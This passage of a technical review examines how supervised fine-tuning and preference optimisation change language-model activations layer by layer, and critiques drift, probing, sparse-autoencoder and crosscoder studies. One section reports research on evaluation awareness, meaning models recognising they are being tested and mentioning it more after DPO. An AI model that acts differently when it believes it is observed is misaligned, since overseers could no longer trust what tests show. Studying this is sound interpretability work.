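Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa recorded activations for 290 inputs at seven depths before and after fine-tuning, and measured drift mainly by Procrustes distance. This is the distance left after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, and it ranges from 0 to about 1.41. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven values from each run,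 where a positive slope means that drift tended to increase towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 ordinary runs.

Billa then repeated some runs with equalised updates. After each training step, the new weights of layer *l* became:

$$W_l^{\mathrm{new}} = W_l + \tau\,\frac{\lVert W_l\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_l\rVert}\,\Delta W_l, \qquad \tau = 0.001$$

Here Δ*W* is the update that ordinary training would have made. Suppose it would change layer 2 by 0.02% and layer 12 by 0.5%. The rescaling keeps the direction of both updates but sets the size of each to 0.1%. If unequal updates were the only cause of late drift, the slope should disappear.

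The table gives the slopes for models trained to predict the next token or, in BERT's case, hidden words. In a sequential layer, the feed-forward network takes the output of attention as input, whereas in a parallel layer both take the same input.

| Model | Layer type | Ordinary updates | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT 125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
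| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia 160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen 350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT 1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Unequal updates therefore can't fully explain late drift in most of these models, though they may explain more than half of it in OPT 1.3B. Layer type seemed to decide the outcome in the small models, but the pattern reversed in the two larger ones. The training objective also matters, since equal updates removed or reversed the slope in all four small next-token models under SimCSE, which trains a model to give different sentences distinct representations.

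With equal updates, drift in Pythia 160M rose from 0.37 near the bottom to 0.96 at 40% of the depth, then fell to 0.48 at the top. The fitted slope is zero because the rise and fall cancel out. In this model, equalising the updates moved the peak from the last layer to the middle of the network.

Billa chose τ to make the total change similar to that of ordinary training, but at 40% of Pythia's depth, drift was 0.09 with ordinary updates and 0.96 with equal ones. Some of the difference in shape between the two conditions may come from the much larger overall change, not only from the balance between layers.

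Nor does equalising the updates isolate what each layer contributes. With *f* for a layer's output, the drift after layer *l* is:

$$s^{l} - b^{l} = \left(s^{l-1} - b^{l-1}\right) + \left(f_s^{l}(s^{l-1}) - f_b^{l}(b^{l-1})\right)$$

The first bracket is drift inherited from the layer below. The second bracket can be large even if training did not change layer *l*, because the layer receives a different input. Drift can therefore build up with depth even when training changes every layer equally. If a slope remains under Billa's control, unequal updates are not its only cause, but this doesn't show that the late layers learned more.

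Billa trained on sentences from Wikipedia and used no instruction data in any run, so the next-token runs use the same loss as SFT but on different data. A similar control on OLMo 2 with Ai2's instruction data would give more direct evidence about SFT.

### Tuning the layers that change least

If late layers drift most, it seems natural to concentrate training there. Zhao, Gong and colleagues found the opposite.

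They first swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models and tested the hybrids. In OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are one to three questions in a thousand, too few to show which layers matter.

Their training experiment produced larger differences. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They divided each model into fifths and placed the matrices in some or all of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. The scores below are for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

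| OLMo 2 size | All layers | Best middle placement | A placement at one end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.28 | 0.375 (second fifth) | not given |
| 13B | 0.27 | 0.30 (second to fourth) | 0.22 (bottom) |
| 32B | 0.29 | 0.32 (second and third) | 0.25 (bottom) |

In the 1B model, tuning only the top fifth scored 0.135, compared with 0.19 for all layers.

The 7B model gains 9.5 percentage points, although the abstract gives 10.2%. If each score came from 1,000 problems, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 2 points. Chance would then be very unlikely to explain the 7B gain, but it could explain the 3-point gains in the larger models, especially since the table shows the best of several placements. Oddly, the 32B model scores lower than the 7B model, so the training or scoring may be limiting the results more than the models' ability does.

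A further test on OLMo 2 13B supports the general pattern. The network was divided into tenths, and accuracy on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises toxic text, rose from 0.450 for the bottom tenth to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the top.

Stability alone can't explain why the middle layers are the best ones to tune, because the bottom fifth is just as stable and does poorly. Zhao, Gong and colleagues suggest that middle layers absorb new information without overwriting what the model already knows, whereas changes to the top layers overwrite it. As evidence, they report the 13B model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on the text of an instruction-following test. It was 14.54 after tuning the middle layers and 14.70 after tuning all layers. This difference of about 1% seems too small to explain large gains in mathematics.

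A more likely explanation is that by the middle of the network, attention has combined the words of a problem, and many layers remain that can use an altered result. Tuning the top fifth mainly changes how the model turns a finished computation into tokens. On this view, drift is a poor guide to where tuning helps, because the layers above can amplify a small change in the middle into large drift at the top. Measuring drift in the models with tuned middle layers would test this. If their top layers also drifted most, that drift could not have come from changes to late weights.

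Billa's results give mixed support for using drift to choose layers. Billa placed LoRA matrices either in the layers with the most drift or in randomly chosen layers. In Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, the high-drift layers did better in five of six comparisons. In BERT, they did better on one objective and worse on two. Spreading the matrices over all layers usually gave the lowest loss, unlike in the experiments on OLMo 2. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Billa used much smaller models and measured training loss rather than test accuracy.

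### Instructions and web text give different profiles

The drift profile depends on both the two checkpoints compared and the prompts used. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B on two kinds of text.

For each text and layer, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations at the last token in each model. The overlap for that text was the fraction of these neighbours that the two models shared, so seven shared neighbours out of ten gave an overlap of 0.7. Like CKA, this measure depends on how a model arranges the texts, but it uses only each text's nearest neighbours.

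On ordinary web text, the two models had similar neighbours at matching layers throughout the network. On IFEval, a set of prompts that test instruction following, their neighbours overlapped much less in the late layers. A researcher who used only web text could have concluded that instruction tuning hardly changed the late layers.

The choice of the last token probably contributes to this. At the end of a news article, both models can predict more of the article. At the end of an instruction, the tuned model predicts the start of a reply, whereas the base model may predict another sentence of the instruction. Late layers, which form the prediction, should then differ most. Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may specialise in functions that instruction tuning targets, but their comparison can't separate a change in how the model represents the instruction from a change in how it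 begins its reply. Google also trained the tuned version with reinforcement learning, so the difference isn't due to SFT alone.

The kind of training can also affect how much activations change at each depth. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports low CKA in the middle layers of large open-weight models after fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks. If that result holds up, the stability found in OLMo 2's middle layers may be specific to a single round of SFT on varied data.

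### Similar activations, different features

High cosine similarity can also hide changes within a layer. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used sparse autoencoders to look for such changes in Gemma 3 1B. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers can often describe a feature in words, such as "legal disclaimers" or "Python code", from the texts that activate it.

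Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the 26-layer model, one for each task. SAEs trained on the original model were used to extract features before and after fine-tuning. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of additional SFT. The table gives the cosine similarity of the activations and of the lists of feature strengths at the end of training.

| Training task | Activations, layers 7 / 13 / 22 | Features, layers 7 / 13 / 22 |
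|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 / 0.992 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.830 / 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 / 0.993 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.909 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.883 / 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 / 0.995 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.957 / 0.873 |

Drift is greatest at layer 22 by both measures, but the features differ much more than the activations. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide substantial changes in meaning.

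The gap is not very surprising, because activations with a high cosine similarity can still differ enough to change many weak features. At a similarity of 0.96, two activations of equal length differ by 28% of that length. Before computing features, the SAE subtracts a fixed vector from each activation, which can remove some of the shared component that keeps the raw similarity high. It then sets features below a threshold to zero, so a slight change can switch a feature off. Chopra reports no baseline that moves the original activations the same distance in random directions and measures how far the features diverge, so we can't tell from the results how much of the feature drift is specific to SFT.

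Chopra also claims that training to refuse harmful requests mainly affects early layers, citing 30 features that switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method selects ten features for each unusual direction of drift it finds, taking those the direction switches most often. The counts therefore reflect only that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The feature similarities for the same task are 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, which suggests more change in the later layer.

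Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and how strongly, rather than creating new ones. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the depth, and applied them to the chat versions. The SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations on chat text only 7–8% worse than the base models' activations on web text. Most of that difference came from the change of text rather than the change of model.

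One explanation may be that the activations had hardly changed. To test this, Galichin and colleagues selected web-text tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle and 12.7% in the late. On these tokens, the base model's SAE still captured much of what was different in the chat model, but only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

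Galichin and colleagues found that the middle layers drift slightly more than the late ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on OLMo 2, because they tested no layers in the final fifth of the model and used web text, on which late layers may change little.

In a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues found base-model features that responded to harmful instructions mainly in the chat model. They combined these features into a direction, and changing the activations along it changed how often the chat model refused. This result goes beyond drift by showing that the repurposed features affect the answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used a dictionary covering both the base and fine-tuned models, and similarly found that SFT repurposed shared features and suppressed some that only the base model had.

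But a base model's SAE can only represent changes using the base model's features, so anything new must appear as a mixture of old features or remain in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* reports that in Pythia models, evidence that a document had been in the fine-tuning data became weaker in the SAE's reconstruction, but detectors recovered much of it from the remainder. The good reconstructions therefore show that most of the activation still fits the old dictionary, but they don't rule out a new feature that is small and important.

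Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features make it possible to measure drift for one concept at a time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines drift as the change in a feature's average strength between two checkpoints. This definition would work equally well for SFT. Following a concept across layers this way is harder, because each SAE is usually trained on a single layer, so features have to be matched between layers.

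### Why drift doesn't locate a concept

According to Billa's summary of earlier work, Merchant and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning changed the later layers of BERT most. Durrani and colleagues (2021) used probes, which test what can be decoded from activations, on three pretrained transformers. They found that linguistic knowledge was spread across the layers before fine-tuning and concentrated in the lower layers afterwards. If both effects occur in one model, drift is largest in the layers that linguistic knowledge has left. Someone who took the layer with the most drift as the concept's new location would then conclude that the concept had moved to later layers when it had moved to lower ones.

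A short calculation shows why drift and a concept's location can come apart. Let δ⁺ and δ⁻ be the average changes that SFT makes to the activations of two classes, such as antonym and comparative prompts. The difference between the class means after SFT is:

$$\mu_s^{+} - \mu_s^{-} = \left(\mu_b^{+} - \mu_b^{-}\right) + \left(\delta^{+} - \delta^{-}\right)$$

Any change that the classes share cancels out when one class mean is subtracted from the other. Suppose that activations have a length of about 100 and the means of two classes are 2 apart. If SFT adds the same vector of length 50 to every activation, the mean shift is 50, but the class means stay 2 apart. If SFT instead moves each class by 1 towards the other, the class means become equal. With equally large classes, the mean shift is then 0, and the cosine similarity between each activation before and after SFT stays above 0.9999.

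Researchers can separate the two cases by measuring δ⁺ and δ⁻ at each layer. This would extend the comparison of harmful and harmless means at layer 15 of Olmo 3.

Even a difference between δ⁺ and δ⁻ may come from a lower layer, since the residual stream carries it upwards, and it may not affect the answer. In OLMo 2 1B, the best layers to patch for antonyms changed during SFT but stayed near the bottom of the network, where Zhao, Gong and colleagues generally found little drift.

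## What preference optimisation adds after supervised fine-tuning

Results so far suggest that preference optimisation changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, as one might expect given that it starts from a model that already follows instructions. Most of the best layers to patch in OLMo 2 1B stayed the same after DPO, and the harm directions at layer 15 of Olmo 3 7B hardly changed. But even a small change can strengthen or weaken a concept at the layers that already carry it, or make different layers carry it.

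### Strength and location

The peak layer of a probe doesn't always tell these two effects apart. This invented example gives probe accuracy at four layers of a 28-layer model:

| | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 12 |
| DPO strengthens it everywhere | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 12 |
| DPO weakens it at layer 12 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 24 |
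| DPO moves it to later layers | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 24 |

In the third row, DPO has lowered accuracy only at layer 12. The peak moves to layer 24 because that was already the second-highest point. In the last row, the signal has become stronger in the late layers and weaker in the early ones. Someone who saw only the peak layers would report the same move in both cases. This problem is especially likely when curves have two humps, as some do in the largest comparison of preference methods.

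### Six methods on three model families

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models with six methods each and used probes to test how well preferences can be decoded at every layer. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. GRPO compares each score with the average score for answers to the same prompt. DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn from fixed pairs of answers. SimPO needs no reference model, and ORPO adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss. KTO needs only single answers labelled as good or bad.

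The "base" models in this study are the public instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B. The study therefore measures the effect of an extra round of preference training on a finished chat model, which may differ from the effect of the first round after SFT. Sinha and colleagues also trained only LoRA matrices on the attention weights, for one pass over UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by an AI model.

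Their probe works on pairs. For each prompt, they took the activation at the final token of the chosen answer and of the rejected answer, and subtracted one from the other:

$$\Delta_l = x_l^{\mathrm{chosen}} - x_l^{\mathrm{rejected}}$$

The probe learned to distinguish Δ from −Δ, and so to identify which of the two answers an AI rater preferred. An appendix gives the position as the final prompt token, but that can't be right because both answers follow the same prompt. The model has not yet processed either answer at that token, so Δ would be zero and the probe would score at chance.

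The table gives the best layer for each model and the probe's accuracy there.

| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19: 0.766 | 11: 0.844 | 24: 0.890 |
| PPO | 18: 0.766 | 11: 0.847 | 22: 0.890 |
| SimPO | 18: 0.766 | 11: 0.846 | 24: 0.891 |
| DPO | 18: 0.767 | 13: 0.803 | 20: 0.847 |
| ORPO | 18: 0.769 | 25: 0.786 | 22: 0.854 |
| GRPO | 19: 0.818 | 13: 0.946 | 20: 0.948 |
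| KTO | 22: 0.922 | 24: 0.958 | 25: 0.970 |

The accuracy of decoding preferences did not change after PPO or SimPO, rose after GRPO and KTO, and fell after DPO and ORPO in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. With 10,000 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.004, so sampling error can't explain the drop of 0.04 after DPO.

DPO's effect on which layer is best is much less clear. The best layer after DPO is one earlier in SmolLM3, two later in Llama and four earlier in Qwen. But for six of the 18 trained models, other tables in the same paper give a best layer that differs by one to three layers. These six include Qwen after DPO, which is listed with layer 22 instead of 20. Differences of this size are therefore weak evidence about DPO's effect.

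KTO and ORPO moved the peak in Llama by 13 and 14 layers, too far to be ordinary noise on a plateau. However, Sinha and colleagues describe the accuracy curves as having two humps, and every best layer in Llama is either between 11 and 13 or at 24 or 25. ORPO's peak accuracy is lower than the untrained model's, and its best layer could have moved because the early hump fell below the late one, as in the third row of the invented example. KTO's late peak is far more accurate than the original early one, so the late layers must have gained accuracy, unless the probes for the two models used different data.

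### How far to trust the scores

The KTO and DPO probes may have been tested on different data. Sinha and colleagues used different versions of UltraFeedback for different methods, and they sampled the probe's pairs from the "corresponding" UltraFeedback data. Some pairs of answers are easier to tell apart than others, so probe accuracy could differ between methods even if the models were identical.

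The small size of the training updates makes this more plausible. DPO, SimPO and KTO used a learning rate of 0.0000005. With the Adam optimiser, each update moves a weight by roughly that amount at most, so even 2,000 updates would move a LoRA weight by only about 0.001. We would expect such small changes to have small effects, as they did with SimPO. KTO hardly changed Llama's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test (6.33 before, 6.31 after), but the probe's accuracy rose from 0.844 to 0.958.

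Different probe data can't explain all the differences between methods, because DPO and SimPO trained on the same version of the data and still differ by 0.04 in Llama and Qwen. Running every probe on the same pairs, or running the original model on each method's pairs, would show how much of the difference comes from the probe data.

Accuracy may also be too high for all the methods. If each pair enters the dataset twice, as Δ and as −Δ, and the cross-validation splits these examples at random, most test examples have a mirror image in the training set. A linear probe that classifies one correctly will nearly always classify the other correctly too. Llama's activations have 3,072 dimensions. In an idealised case with 10,000 pairs and that many independent dimensions, a least-squares probe would fit about 75% of its training pairs even if the labels were random, and most of the excess over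 chance would carry over to the test set. Sinha and colleagues don't say whether they kept the two copies on the same side of each split, but a shuffled-label test would reveal the problem.

Their explanations for the differences between methods don't fit their own experiments very well. They attribute KTO's high accuracy to a heavier penalty on bad answers, but their runs weighted good and bad answers equally. They also suggest that training directly on the gap between two answers' probabilities damages the encoding of preferences, but SimPO trains on that gap too and did no damage. Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO training, so the ORPO probe results come from a broken model.

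### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A fall in probe accuracy doesn't show what happened to the features behind it. To look at these, Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that cover two models at once. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has one direction for each feature. A crosscoder has two, one for rebuilding the original model's activation and one for rebuilding the trained model's activation on the same text. If *d_b* and *d_a* are these two directions, two numbers summarise what training did to the feature:

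$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d_a\rVert}{\lVert d_b\rVert + \lVert d_a\rVert}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{d_b \cdot d_a}{\lVert d_b\rVert\,\lVert d_a\rVert}$$

The first, ρ, shows which model uses the feature. If the feature's length is 0.9 in the original model and 0.1 in the trained one, ρ is 0.1 and the feature belongs almost entirely to the original. If the lengths are equal, ρ is 0.5 and the models share the feature. The angle θ shows whether training changed the feature's direction. A shared feature with a small angle has kept its direction, while an angle of 90° means the two models represent it along unrelated directions. Together, ρ and θ measure drift feature by feature, but they don't show whether the features affect the answer.

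Most features were still shared between the two models after each of the six methods. Sinha and colleagues report that DPO rotated more of the shared features, while ORPO weakened many of them. They interpret these as two ways of making preferences harder to decode. KTO added new features, which they link to its higher accuracy.

The broad result is believable, since small updates should leave most features in place, but the finer categories are doubtful. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a feature counted as belonging only to the trained model if it scored above 0.5. A feature only 1% longer in the trained model than in the original would therefore count as new, so the new features after KTO may be old ones that grew slightly. The crosscoders also covered different layers for different methods. In Llama, they covered layers 12 to 14 for DPO but 23 to 25 for KTO, so differences between the two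 methods' features may come from depth rather than training. Between 94% and 97% of the features in each crosscoder never became active, which leaves few usable features.

Comparing a concept's strength and location across methods would require one crosscoder for each layer, or at least the same layers for every method. Training each crosscoder around the layer where a probe performs best assumes in advance where the concept is.

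### Higher accuracy in a small Qwen model

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Galatolo and Beloucif trained probes at each of the 28 layers of Qwen 3 0.6B to tell chosen answers from rejected ones in Nectar, another collection of rated answers. At most layers, the probes were more accurate on the preference-optimised model than on the pretrained one. Accuracy peaked around layer 15, so the signal would have become stronger without moving to different layers.

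However, the two studies compare different things:

| | Six-method study | Qwen 3 0.6B study |
|---|---|---|
| Model before | Instruction-tuned | Pretrained |
| Model after | One added round of LoRA training | Preference-optimised model, including SFT |
| Answer pairs | UltraFeedback | Nectar, UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF |
| Probe input | Difference between two answers | One answer at a time |
| Pairs for the probe | 10,000 | 500 for training |

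The second row matters most. Any gain in Qwen 3 0.6B could have come from SFT, preference optimisation or both, so the result can't show that preference training raises accuracy. There may not even be a gain, since accuracy on Nectar was 75.3% before and 76.3% after, with 95% confidence intervals of ±4.0 and ±2.5 points. The advantage at many layers adds little evidence, because neighbouring layers are not independent tests.

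The two studies also don't conflict when they use the same data. On UltraFeedback, accuracy in Qwen3 0.6B fell from 62.1% to 60.0%, the same direction as DPO's effect on Qwen3 4B, although the fall is within the error. Across three model families and three datasets, accuracy rose in six cases and fell in three, and Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that the choice of dataset matters more than the stage of training.

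Their accuracies on UltraFeedback are between 60% and 63%, while the untrained models in the six-method study scored between 77% and 89%. The larger training set could explain some of this gap, as could mirrored pairs on both sides of the split.

Preference training might strengthen a signal in some cases and weaken it in others. On the standard datasets, Galatolo and Beloucif found that the mean activations of chosen and rejected answers lay up to 40% further apart after SFT and preference optimisation. On PRISM, which records the preferences of people from many countries, the two means were clearly separate in the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B but much closer together after post-training. Training on one group's preferences may therefore make another group's harder to find, though the evidence is mostly visual.

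Galatolo and Beloucif also show that a decodable preference may have no effect on the answer. When they asked the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B directly which of two answers was better, it was right 50% of the time on all three datasets, the same as guessing. A probe on the pretrained model was right 58% to 75% of the time. Even if preference training sharpened the signal at layer 15, a model of this size might not use it to judge answers.

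### Matching layers between SFT and DPO checkpoints

Unlike these experiments, *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, October 2026) compares an SFT checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint made from it. The study uses Tülu 3 8B, which Ai2 built from Llama 3.1 8B and released after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. It measures drift by testing whether two checkpoints group the same tokens together.

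They ran 5,000 sentences from Wikipedia through each checkpoint and kept the activations of 100,000 tokens. At each layer, an algorithm sorted the tokens into clusters, which Specht and colleagues treat as concepts. A token can belong partly to several clusters or to none. With *P_ic* for the degree to which token *i* belongs to cluster *c* in one checkpoint, the similarity of two tokens is:

$$s_P(i,j) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \lvert P_{ic} - P_{jc}\rvert$$

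This is 1 for two tokens with the same memberships and 0 for two that belong fully to different clusters. The second checkpoint has its own clusters *Q*. The alignment score compares the two similarities for every pair of tokens:

$$\mathrm{CBA} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_{i<j}\,\lvert s_P(i,j) - s_Q(i,j)\rvert$$

The method doesn't require the clusters to correspond, so it can compare any layer of one checkpoint with any layer of another. For example, if DPO moved concepts up by four layers, layer 16 of the SFT model would best match layer 20 of the DPO model.

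Specht and colleagues found no such offset. Corresponding layers matched strongly in every comparison between Tülu 3 checkpoints. The largest change came between the base model and SFT. DPO and the final stage changed the early layers little, and the DPO model and the final model scored about 0.85 to 0.86 at most layers. Every pair of checkpoints stayed above 0.8 across most of the network.

These scores make the clusterings seem more similar than they are. In the later layers, only about 40% of tokens belong to a cluster, and two tokens outside all clusters count as perfectly similar. If 40% of tokens belonged fully to one of many small clusters and the rest to none, two unrelated sets of clusters would score about 0.64. It would also help to know how similar two clusterings of the same checkpoint are. They would probably score less than 1 too, so 0.86 might be close to the highest score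 the method can give.

The match between corresponding layers is decent evidence that DPO doesn't shift the whole network's concepts up or down, but it is weak evidence about any single concept. In the related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same method finds about 290 clusters per layer, and one of them could move ten layers without much effect on the average. Wikipedia text is also poorly suited to detecting the effects of DPO, which trains the model on answers to requests.

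The exception to this smooth pattern is between layers 14 and 15, where alignment drops in most comparisons. It then stays low until about layer 22. To see what changes, Specht and colleagues matched clusters of the SFT and DPO models one to one, leaving a cluster unmatched if no partner was close enough. Layer 15 had more unmatched clusters than layer 14, and some of its matches made little sense, such as "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols".

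They conclude that DPO changes which concepts the model represents from layer 15 onwards. But the same drop in agreement occurs between most other pairs of checkpoints, so it isn't specific to DPO. Clusters at these depths may be harder to find reliably, in which case even two runs on one checkpoint would disagree more at layer 15 than at layer 14.

### Evaluation awareness and other concepts in Talkie

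Researchers have to track each concept separately to learn whether DPO affects some differently from others. In a blog post, bigsnarfdude (2026) tracked about ten concepts across the base, SFT and final DPO checkpoints of Talkie, a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. The post is informal and uses only 50 prompt pairs per concept and one random seed. After drafting it, bigsnarfdude added a warning about failed controls.

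One of the concepts is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Others concern authority, monitoring and deployment. "Social gaze" compares prompts in which other people are watching with prompts in which nobody is. For each concept and layer, bigsnarfdude measured the distance between the mean activations of the two sets of prompts, relative to the length of the activations:

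$$r_l = \frac{\lVert \mu_l^{+} - \mu_l^{-}\rVert}{\text{typical length of } x_l}$$

This belongs with the decoding measures, although, like any difference between means, it ignores the spread within each set.

| Concept | Earlier peak layer | Peak layer after DPO | Interpretation in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | 25 (SFT) | 25 | DPO strengthens it in place |
| Social gaze | 15 (base) | 15 | DPO strengthens it in place |
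| Authority, monitoring, deployment | 21–23 (base) | 37–38 | DPO moves it to late layers |

If this held up, DPO could have both effects in one model, depending on the concept. But the post's controls weaken the claim about strength. When bigsnarfdude ran the same analysis on unrelated contrasts, such as sentences about transport, the distance between the means grew by a factor of 4.1 from the base model to the final one. For prompts about an emergency, one of the target concepts, it grew by a factor of only 2.8. The final model apparently separates all kinds of text more strongly, so the increase for evaluation awareness could be part of that general change. Social gaze had no control.

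The author argues that this problem does not affect the moves between layers, because they depend on where each curve peaks and not on its height. That is partly right, since the peaks for evaluation awareness and social gaze did not move. But the post gives no peak layers for the unrelated contrasts. If sentences about transport also came to peak at layer 37, the move would have nothing to do with authority or monitoring. Layer 37 is close to the output, so a peak there would be unsurprising for any contrast.

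The late peak for authority was weaker with a second set of prompts in older vocabulary than with the modern prompts. The author concedes that vocabulary accounts for some of the apparent relocation.

It is also uncertain whether DPO caused the move. The post's clearest comparison is between the base and final models, so it includes the effect of SFT. Measurements from the intermediate SFT checkpoint were noisy, so bigsnarfdude turned to Olmo 3 7B for a cleaner sequence. In that model, six of eight concepts had moved to later layers by the end of training. That comparison used the base, SFT and final checkpoints but not the DPO checkpoint, so it can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the reinforcement learning that followed.

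For evaluation awareness, the Olmo 3 results contradict the Talkie results. In Olmo 3, the signal was strongest in the base model, at layers 12 to 18, and became weaker with post-training. The post also cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that after SFT a larger Olmo 3 model mentioned being tested, and that DPO made it do so more often. The two Olmo results may both be right, because a model could mention being tested more often without any change in how well the concept can be decoded. Neither result shows that DPO moves evaluation awareness to other layers.

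Finally, bigsnarfdude tested whether three of the strongest directions in Talkie affected its answers, including those for authority at layer 37 and social gaze at layer 15. Removing them changed the compliance rate no more than removing random directions did. At layer 15, random changes alone shifted compliance by 16 to 27 percentage points. The authority signal is large at layer 37, but there is no evidence that the model uses it there. Copying activations from a preference-tuned model into its base model tests for such an effect more directly.

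Whether DPO changes a model's weights less than SFT does seems to depend on how the developers train the model. In Talkie's feed-forward layers, the weights changed four to six times as much between the SFT and final checkpoints as between the base and SFT checkpoints. In Tülu 3, by contrast, DPO left about 81% of the SFT model's parameters unchanged, whereas SFT had altered most of them (Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025, cited by Specht and colleagues).

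### How DPO reduces toxicity

Toxic language is a good test case because DPO clearly reduces it when the rejected answers in the training pairs are toxic. It is difficult to find out which layers are responsible for the reduction.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) found that DPO reduces toxicity mostly through small shifts in a great many neurons, which add up to less toxic output. Switching off "toxic neurons", the units in the feed-forward networks whose output makes toxic words more likely, explained only 2.5% to 24% of the effect, depending on the model. Listing the layers that contain toxic neurons is therefore not enough to locate the effect.

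This evidence concerns what changes the model's answer, and it suggests that the effect is unlikely to come from a single location. Toxicity could still be as easy to decode as before. If thousands of neurons each push the output slightly away from toxic words, the model may still represent that a text is toxic at the same layers.

In their six-method study, Sinha and colleagues make a stronger claim about layers, that DPO makes toxic features harder to decode in early layers and shifts them to later ones. They cite *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) for this claim and ran no experiments on toxicity themselves, so their study adds no evidence for it.

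The statement also combines two claims that need separate evidence. If toxicity became harder to decode in early layers and nothing else changed, the peak would still move to a later layer, as in the third row of the invented example. To show that DPO shifts toxicity to later layers, researchers would have to find that decoding improves in those layers when they compare the SFT and DPO checkpoints on the same texts and at the same token position.

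## Swapping layers and activations between checkpoints

When a model answers a question differently after training, the training may have changed what the model represents about the text, or it may have changed the readout, which is how the model turns those representations into an answer. Probing each checkpoint separately can't show which of these changed, but researchers can test this by combining parts of two checkpoints.

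### Three ways to combine two checkpoints

The first method, probe transfer, concerns what can be decoded.

1. Train a probe at one layer on the base model's activations.
2. Test it on the SFT model's activations at the same layer and token position, using held-out texts.
3. Compare its score with that of a probe trained on the SFT model.

If the scores match, the direction that separates the classes in the base model still separates them after SFT. Laubrock calls any drop in score the transfer deficit, and standardises each checkpoint's activations first so that a shift shared by all texts doesn't count as a drop.

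The other two methods test what changes the answer. Model stitching runs the first ℓ layers of one checkpoint and the remaining layers of the other, passing the residual stream on unchanged. With *G* for a block of layers and *L* for the top layer, a hybrid with base layers at the bottom computes:

$$y = G_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{\,\ell+1 \to L}\left(G_{\mathrm{base}}^{\,1 \to \ell}(x)\right)$$

Repeating this for many values of ℓ shows how many layers must come from a checkpoint before the hybrid answers as that checkpoint does.

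Patching between checkpoints limits the swap to part of the prompt. The researcher runs the donor checkpoint on a prompt and stores its residual stream after layer *k*. The researcher then runs the recipient checkpoint on the same prompt, replaces its activations after layer *k* with the donor's at the chosen positions, and lets the recipient's remaining layers run. The patching experiments on OLMo 2's instructions instead kept the weights fixed and changed the prompt.

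Patching every position after layer *k* gives the same hybrid as stitching at layer *k*, so agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation.

To score the answers, Laubrock uses *d′*, which measures how well they separate two classes:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUROC})$$

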